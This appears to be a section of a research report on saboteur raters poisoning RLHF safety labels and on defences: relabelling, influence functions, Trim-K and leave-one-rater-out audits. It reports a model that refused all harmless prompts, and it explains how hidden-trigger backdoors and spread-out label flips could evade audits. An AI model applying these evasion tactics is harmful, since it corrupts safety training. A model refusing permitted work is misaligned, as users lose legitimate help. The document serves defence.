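A strict safety threshold can remove honest raters who judge some harms differently from their colleagues. Suppose most raters match their colleagues on 90% of safety comparisons, but members of a minority group match on only 65% because of such differences. The five-comparison rule would flag under 1% of the majority and 24% of the minority, about 27 times the majority's rate. The remaining raters would agree with each other more, which the developer could mistake for better data.

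*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how widely safety judgements can vary. In the study, 123 people in the United States, recruited to balance age, gender and ethnicity, rated the same 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%.

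A rater who always agreed with the crowd would thus match the experts on only 66% of conversations. If a developer used the experts as the reference, many honest raters would look unreliable, and some saboteurs who approved harmful replies would agree with the majority.

Raters in some demographic groups also agreed with each other more than raters in others, and the differences depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters were more likely to share their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues warn that a diverse pool produces more disagreement, which makes it harder to define a good rater. They removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, based on signs such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Checking for these signs doesn't penalize careful raters with unpopular views, but it would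 also miss a careful saboteur.

Dissenters may also know more about a particular harm. In *DisaBench*, each rater gave their highest harm ratings to categories related to their own experience of disability. This is weak evidence because there were only four raters, but a filter based on agreement could remove the people best able to recognize some harms.

A strict filter could also push the data towards refusal, because it would remove the less consistent raters, who judged prompts less harmful in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

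*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons raters disagree about safety. They may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge only the reply. The rules may be ambiguous, as when they prohibit offensive language without saying whether a teacher may quote it. Raters may also hold different values. Better training would fix the first problem and clearer rules would fix the second, but the third requires a decision about whose values count. Removing every rater whose agreement score falls below a threshold treats all three as poor work.

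Agreement checks can even favour a mistake that many honest raters share. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Raters who shared this preference would have agreed with one another, and a rater who marked down the irrelevant number would have looked unreliable.

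### How few safety labels change refusals

Mu and colleagues offer the best evidence that a small amount of safety data can have a large effect. They compared a model trained only for helpfulness with one that also learned from human ratings of answers to about 5,900 safety-related prompts, including some harmless ones that the model should answer. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's data and 3% of the example answers that the policy learned to imitate.

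On unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the share of answers without disallowed content rose from 69.3% to 99.8%. This increase can't be attributed to the comparisons alone, because the example answers changed too. The helpful-only model also avoided disallowed content more than two thirds of the time without any safety labels, so some refusals came from something other than those labels.

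A mistake during the project is clearer evidence about comparisons. The first model trained on the human safety data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had included a bad refusal, so well-rated refusals outnumbered poorly rated ones by three to one. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal and retrained the model, which then stopped refusing everything but still refused about 15% of harmless prompts in human tests.

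An imbalance within 1% of the reward model's data therefore made the model refuse all of these harmless requests. No individual label needed to be wrong, so an agreement check might have found nothing.

Smaller sets of safety data can affect refusals too. When Mu and colleagues trained with only 518 human-labelled answers, the model was slightly less safe and refused needlessly slightly more often than with the full set. That run still used all the safety prompts for reinforcement learning, so only the labelled data was reduced.

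*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained models on the same 443 pairs with labels from two sources. Changing the source changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 5.1 percentage points but had no clear effect on the rate for toxic ones. The labels that led to fewer refusals also led to more answers that hit the length limit, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more helpful answers.

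*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256 to 2,048 safety examples. At every dataset size, models trained on explanations of why a request was unsafe wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than models also trained on explicit refusals. The examples were answers to imitate rather than comparisons, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how many flipped comparisons would matter.

#### One rater's share of the safety labels

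None of these experiments tested one person reversing their share of the labels. If 40 raters equally divide 42,500 comparisons and 5% concern safety, each rater labels about 53 of the 2,125 safety comparisons. A lone saboteur who reversed all of theirs would corrupt 2.5% of the safety labels.

Suppose all the safety comparisons are so similar that the reward model gives them the same gap in reward between the safer and the less safe answer. If any two honest raters agree on 90% of the comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 2.89. If one of the 40 raters reverses every judgment, the gap falls to 2.51, and if four do, it falls to 1.80. It would take 20 to remove the preference for safer answers.

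A single rater could have more influence over a narrow subject that few others label. The dishonest platform in Entezami and Naseh's study noticeably changed chatbots by flipping about 390 hate-speech labels, but these were a quarter of all the labels on that subject. A rater who supplied a quarter of the labels on some subject could do the same and keep a high overall agreement score, if that subject made up only a small part of their work. To catch this, the developer would need to check agreement by subject, and may have few audited comparisons for each one.

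### Projects that label only safety comparisons

Some projects give raters only safety comparisons, so a rater who reverses labels has no ordinary comparisons to keep their agreement score high. Someone who reversed every label would match on 10% of comparisons instead of 90%, and almost any threshold would catch them. A saboteur can flip only some labels without being caught, but each flipped label may have more influence. If one of five raters reversed every label, the gap in the previous example would fall from 2.89 to 1.20.

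Dilution can return if the developer checks batches of work instead of individual annotators. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 first inspected 20% of the labels in a batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% passed. A human team then checked 10% and required 85% to pass, and researchers made a final random inspection. If each of the project's 28 annotators had contributed equally to a batch and honest labels passed 90% of the time, one annotator who reversed every label would have lowered the pass rate to about 87%, still above both standards. Two would have lowered it to about 84%, just below the human team's standard. The paper doesn't say how the project divided batches among annotators, so this calculation illustrates a weakness of batch checks in general.

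A saboteur can also target one subject within a safety project. *PKU-SafeRLHF* has 19 categories of harm, including drugs, cybercrime and animal abuse. If the categories were equally common and didn't overlap, each would be about 5% of the work, and reversing the judgments in one would lower a rater's agreement score on safety comparisons by only about four points.

Scoring all 19 categories separately would expose this but cause many more false alarms. With five audited comparisons per category, about 15% of honest raters would fall below the cut-off in at least one category if their agreement rate were 90%, and more than 99% would if it were 65%. A low category score could help a developer decide whose work to examine more closely, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss someone.

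### Flips that share a hidden trigger

All the comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's trigger experiment concerned harmlessness, so no ordinary work diluted the 212 flips that misled the reward model.

A prolific rater in a similar project might label 1,700 comparisons, adding the trigger to 212 of them and flipping those labels. If honest agreement is 90%, the rater's safety score falls to 80%, and the five-comparison rule flags the rater only 6% of the time. Agreement on the triggered comparisons alone would be 10%, but a reviewer would need to know the trigger word or phrase to calculate that figure. Sorting comparisons by subject wouldn't help if the trigger appeared in prompts about many kinds of harm.

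A second rater might notice a strange word such as SUDO in a prompt, but an ordinary question such as "What do you think?", which *PoisonBench* used, would be much easier to miss. Anthropic's original data collection usually had no second rater.

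## Checks that look beyond average agreement

Besides checking agreement scores, a developer can defend against malicious raters by deciding who labels each comparison and how training treats doubtful labels, and by measuring how one person's labels changed the reward model.

### Separating prompts from labels

The trigger attack relies on the same person writing the prompts and labelling the replies. Rando and Tramèr suggested giving these jobs to different people but didn't test the effect.

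In theory, the split should protect well against their attack. Suppose the developer assigns prompts to raters at random and saboteurs do a share s of the rating. Honest raters then label 1 − s of the triggered prompts, however many the saboteurs write. The saboteurs would therefore need to do more than half of the rating to reverse the reward model's preference on triggered prompts (own derivation). When each person does both jobs, two raters out of 40 could be enough to reverse it.

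A saboteur who knows about the split can avoid secret words and instead flip labels based on something that already appears in other people's prompts, such as a particular subject. The split also doesn't help against a general bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If raters can choose their own tasks, a colluder could look for prompts that contain the trigger and label those.

### Relabelling a random sample

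Suppose a developer sends each comparison to a second rater with probability r. A corrupted comparison escapes relabelling with probability 1 − r, so k of them all escape with probability (1 − r)^k. The chance of relabelling at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^k

The table applies this formula to 10 corrupted comparisons, to the 53 safety comparisons that one of 40 raters would label in an earlier example, and to the 212 that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward model (own calculations).

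| Share relabelled (r) | k = 10 | k = 53 | k = 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 23% | 65% |
| 1% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 5% | 40% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The second rater must also disagree with the flipped label. If honest raters agree on a share t of the targeted comparisons, r in the formula becomes r × t. For 212 flips, r = 1% and t = 0.90, the chance of at least one disagreement is 85%. A saboteur who knows about the check can lower this chance by flipping close calls, where t is small.

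One disagreement is weak evidence of a malicious flip, because honest raters often disagree. If the developer relabels 5% of 42,500 comparisons and honest raters agree 80% of the time, there will be about 420 honest disagreements and only about 10 caused by the 212 flips, so about 2% of the disagreements come from flips (own calculation).

Looking for words that the disagreements share is more informative. About 11 of the relabelled comparisons would contain the secret word, and second raters would contradict the labels on nine or ten of them. For an ordinary word that appears in 10 relabelled comparisons, the chance of at least nine honest disagreements is about 4 in a million. An auditor could therefore test 10,000 words and expect almost no false alarms (own calculation, treating comparisons as independent). The search would probably miss a trigger that is a topic or a common phrase. It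 would also fail if the developer relabelled only 1% of comparisons, since only about two of those would contain the word.

#### Patterns between pairs of raters

The same second labels can be used to detect colluders with Traganitis and Giannakis's pairwise method, which checks for agreement rates that honest, independent raters wouldn't produce. Suppose honest raters agree with each other 80% of the time, and two saboteurs flip the same comparisons, which lowers their agreement with honest raters to 70%. If the saboteurs' errors were independent, they would agree with each other about 63% of the time. Because they flip the same comparisons, they agree 80% of the time (own calculation, assuming two equally likely labels).

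A lone saboteur produces no such anomaly because, under the method's assumptions, their agreement with each honest rater looks just like that of an honest but less accurate rater (own derivation). The method also assumes that saboteurs can't see honest raters' labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who copies some of those labels to look normal.

### Tracing the influence of a label

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this to find labels that make a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted comparisons, called the validation set. The influence of comparison d is

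I(d) = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on that comparison, and ∇L(validation) is the gradient of the loss on the validation set of trusted comparisons. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how strongly the training data constrains the model's parameters. A positive result means giving the label more weight would increase the validation loss, so the label is probably harmful.

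Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large reward model. Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

#### How many flips it finds

In each of two experiments, the researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one, and 4.17% to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers in the other. The validation sets contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and 171 in which they had preferred the less flattering one.

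AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence method ranks labels by how unlikely they are under the reward model, which gives the same order as the loss-based filter tried on RankPoison.

| Measure | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
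| Unflipped labels flagged when influence catches 80% of flips | 34% | 51% |
| Share of flagged labels that are flips (own arithmetic) | 14% | 6% |

Influence was clearly better than confidence, but a developer who deleted every flagged label would lose a third to a half of the good data. The scores are more useful for deciding which labels to review first.

A test on Anthropic's original labels supports this use. Four people who couldn't see those labels reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence on the length validation set and disagreed with the original label on 47. In a random sample of 100, they disagreed on 13. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. Two reviewers had co-written the paper. The random samples also show how often honest reviewers may disagree with ordinary labels.

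Correcting labels automatically can make the reward model copy the validation set's preferences too closely. When Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels that scored as most harmful for length, accuracy on comparisons with a shorter preferred answer rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, above the 58.5% of a model trained without the added flips. But accuracy on comparisons with a longer preferred answer fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. The gain on shorter answers is also partly circular, because the researchers measured it on the same comparisons they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

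#### When the validation set misses the target

The method depends heavily on what the validation set contains. When Min and colleagues used comparisons in which people had preferred the longer answer, the AUC for length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202, which is worse than guessing, because the flips now appeared to help the model. With 145 HelpSteer2 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer, as in the original set, the AUC was 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts and answers differ from those in Anthropic's dataset, so even a validation set aimed at the right bias can work poorly if it doesn't resemble the training data. The set's size mattered much less, and 50 well-chosen comparisons were enough to detect both biases.

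Flips tied to a secret trigger are harder to detect. In the earlier simplified model, the reward gap is w·h without the trigger and (w + v)·h with it, and changing the weight of a triggered comparison changes only v. If the validation set contains no triggered prompts, the validation loss depends only on w, so every triggered flip has exactly zero influence (own derivation). Real reward models share parameters between prompts, so some influence might remain, but the experiments didn't include triggers.

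They also didn't include an attacker who knew about the check. Such an attacker would look for behaviour that the validation set doesn't cover.

Min and colleagues scored individual labels, but averaging each rater's scores could be much more sensitive. If flipped and unflipped labels have normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUC of 0.80 means flipped labels score 1.19 standard deviations higher on average. A rater who flipped 12.5% of 1,062 labels would then have an average score nearly five standard errors above that of an honest rater (own calculation). This assumes that honest raters don't differ systematically from one another. An honest rater who likes longer answers would also stand out, so a high average would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove sabotage.

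### Training that tolerates flipped labels

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change the loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested several ways of doing this for DPO. One comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) and assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed at random. If ℓ(z) is the ordinary loss at a gap of z, the corrected loss is

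((1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

Subtracting the second term cancels the average effect of random flips. The expected corrected loss is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z) / (1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(z), the loss on the true label.

Targeted flips break the assumption. The correction strengthens any majority in the labels, including one that an attacker has created. In the earlier group of 100 similar comparisons, honest raters split 88 to 12. If 30% of labels flip at random, the split becomes about 65 to 35, and the corrected loss with ε = 0.3 recovers 88 to 12. But if an attacker aims 50 flips at the group, the split becomes 38 to 62, and the same correction exaggerates it to 20 to 80 (own calculation).

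#### A guarantee against any choice of flips

Yang and colleagues designed their own method, Trim-K, for deliberate flips. The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flips. Trim-K then calculates how strongly a flip on each comparison could affect training:

score = β × the distance between the two answers' feature vectors

Before training, one check removes the K comparisons with the highest scores. The score is the same whichever answer the rater marked, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

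The method comes with a guarantee for models that score answers from fixed features. If the data contains at most K flips, the gradient during training differs from the gradient on the full, clean dataset by no more than

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score left after trimming. The first part is the cost of discarding good data, and the second is the effect of flips that survive. Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the finished model can move, provided that training stays within a bounded region.

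The guarantee holds for every choice of flips, including choices by an attacker who knows the method. But it may not improve much on having no defence. Without one, K flips can change the gradient by at most S / N, which is never larger than the limit above (own derivation), so the formula doesn't prove that trimming reduces the worst possible damage. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter limit based on the actual harm from discarding data, but a developer would need the clean labels to calculate it.

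#### Results with 30% of labels flipped

In the main experiments, the researchers used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They trained 384 weights on top of a fixed text encoder rather than training a whole language model.

The table shows the KL divergence between each model's preferences and those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Zero means no difference. Some versions penalize moving away from the starting parameters. WDPO is an existing method designed for training data that differs from the data the model is used on.

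| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring comparisons | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
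| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Chowdhury and colleagues' loss performed best against random flips but worst against targeted ones. Trim-K worked very well when the flips were exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flips, along with many useful honest labels, and did worse than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against that attack.

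The targeted attack, from the same team's *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, used flips chosen to mislead ordinary DPO. None of the attacks was designed to get around Trim-K, so only the guarantee covers an attacker who knows the defence.

Each defence also distorts the model when the labels are clean. With no flips, setting K to 48,000 moved Trim-K's model 0.018 away from the clean one and Soft-Trim-K's 0.007. The penalty alone moved the model 0.069, more than random flips moved ordinary DPO.

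These drawbacks matter most for small attacks, which are the more likely threat from a few raters. In tests on three datasets with 6,000 comparisons each, flipping 5% of labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015 and every version with the penalty by 0.023 to 0.039. But the penalized versions did better than ordinary DPO on all three datasets once the attacker flipped 20% or more.

Choosing K is difficult too. When the true share of flips was 20%, the researchers chose the K that brought each model closest to the clean model, which a real developer wouldn't have. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough for the guarantee to apply.

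Trim-K also seems poorly suited to catching secret triggers. If triggered comparisons had typical scores, removing the 212 highest-scoring comparisons from a dataset of 42,537 would remove only about one of the 212 corrupted ones (own calculation).

### Training without one rater

A developer can measure one rater's effect more directly by training the reward model twice, once with all the labels and once without that rater's, and comparing the two models' scores on the same answers. With 40 raters, checking everyone takes 41 training runs. Adding up the influence scores of a rater's labels takes less compute and gives an approximate answer, but it becomes less accurate for raters who supplied much of the data.

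In the earlier safety example, one of 40 raters reversed every judgment and lowered the best-fitting reward gap from 2.89 to 2.51. Leaving out that rater would restore the gap to 2.89, while leaving out an honest rater would barely change it. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the developer would need to compare the effect of leaving out a rater with the effect of leaving out random sets of labels of the same size.

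An auditor who trains one reward model on all the labels and another without a given rater's labels would learn more by comparing them on that rater's own prompts than on ordinary ones. The 212 corrupted comparisons didn't lower the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model on ordinary prompts, so testing on those wouldn't reveal the rater who supplied the comparisons. On the rater's prompts that contain the secret word, the model trained on all the labels would often favour the harmful answer, while the other model would usually favour the safer one. The auditor could sort the rater's comparisons by how much the two models differ and read the ones at the top, without knowing the secret word in advance.

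A rater whose removal changes the reward model a lot isn't necessarily a saboteur, because an honest specialist could also have a large effect. If only one rater knows enough to judge questions about drug interactions, leaving out that rater's labels would considerably change the model's scores on those questions. An auditor would have to read the comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

Large groups are harder to catch this way, as Fang and colleagues found with their similar defence for crowdsourcing.

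An attacker who knows about the check can spread the flipped labels over several people or accounts. If 16 raters each corrupt 133 of 42,500 comparisons, removing all the labels from one of them lowers the poisoned share only from 5% to 4.8%. Rando and Tramèr's reward model behaved almost the same at 4% as at 5%, so removing any one of these raters would change little. The developer could leave out two raters at a time, but 40 raters make 780 pairs, and removing two malicious raters would still leave 14 in the data (own calculations).
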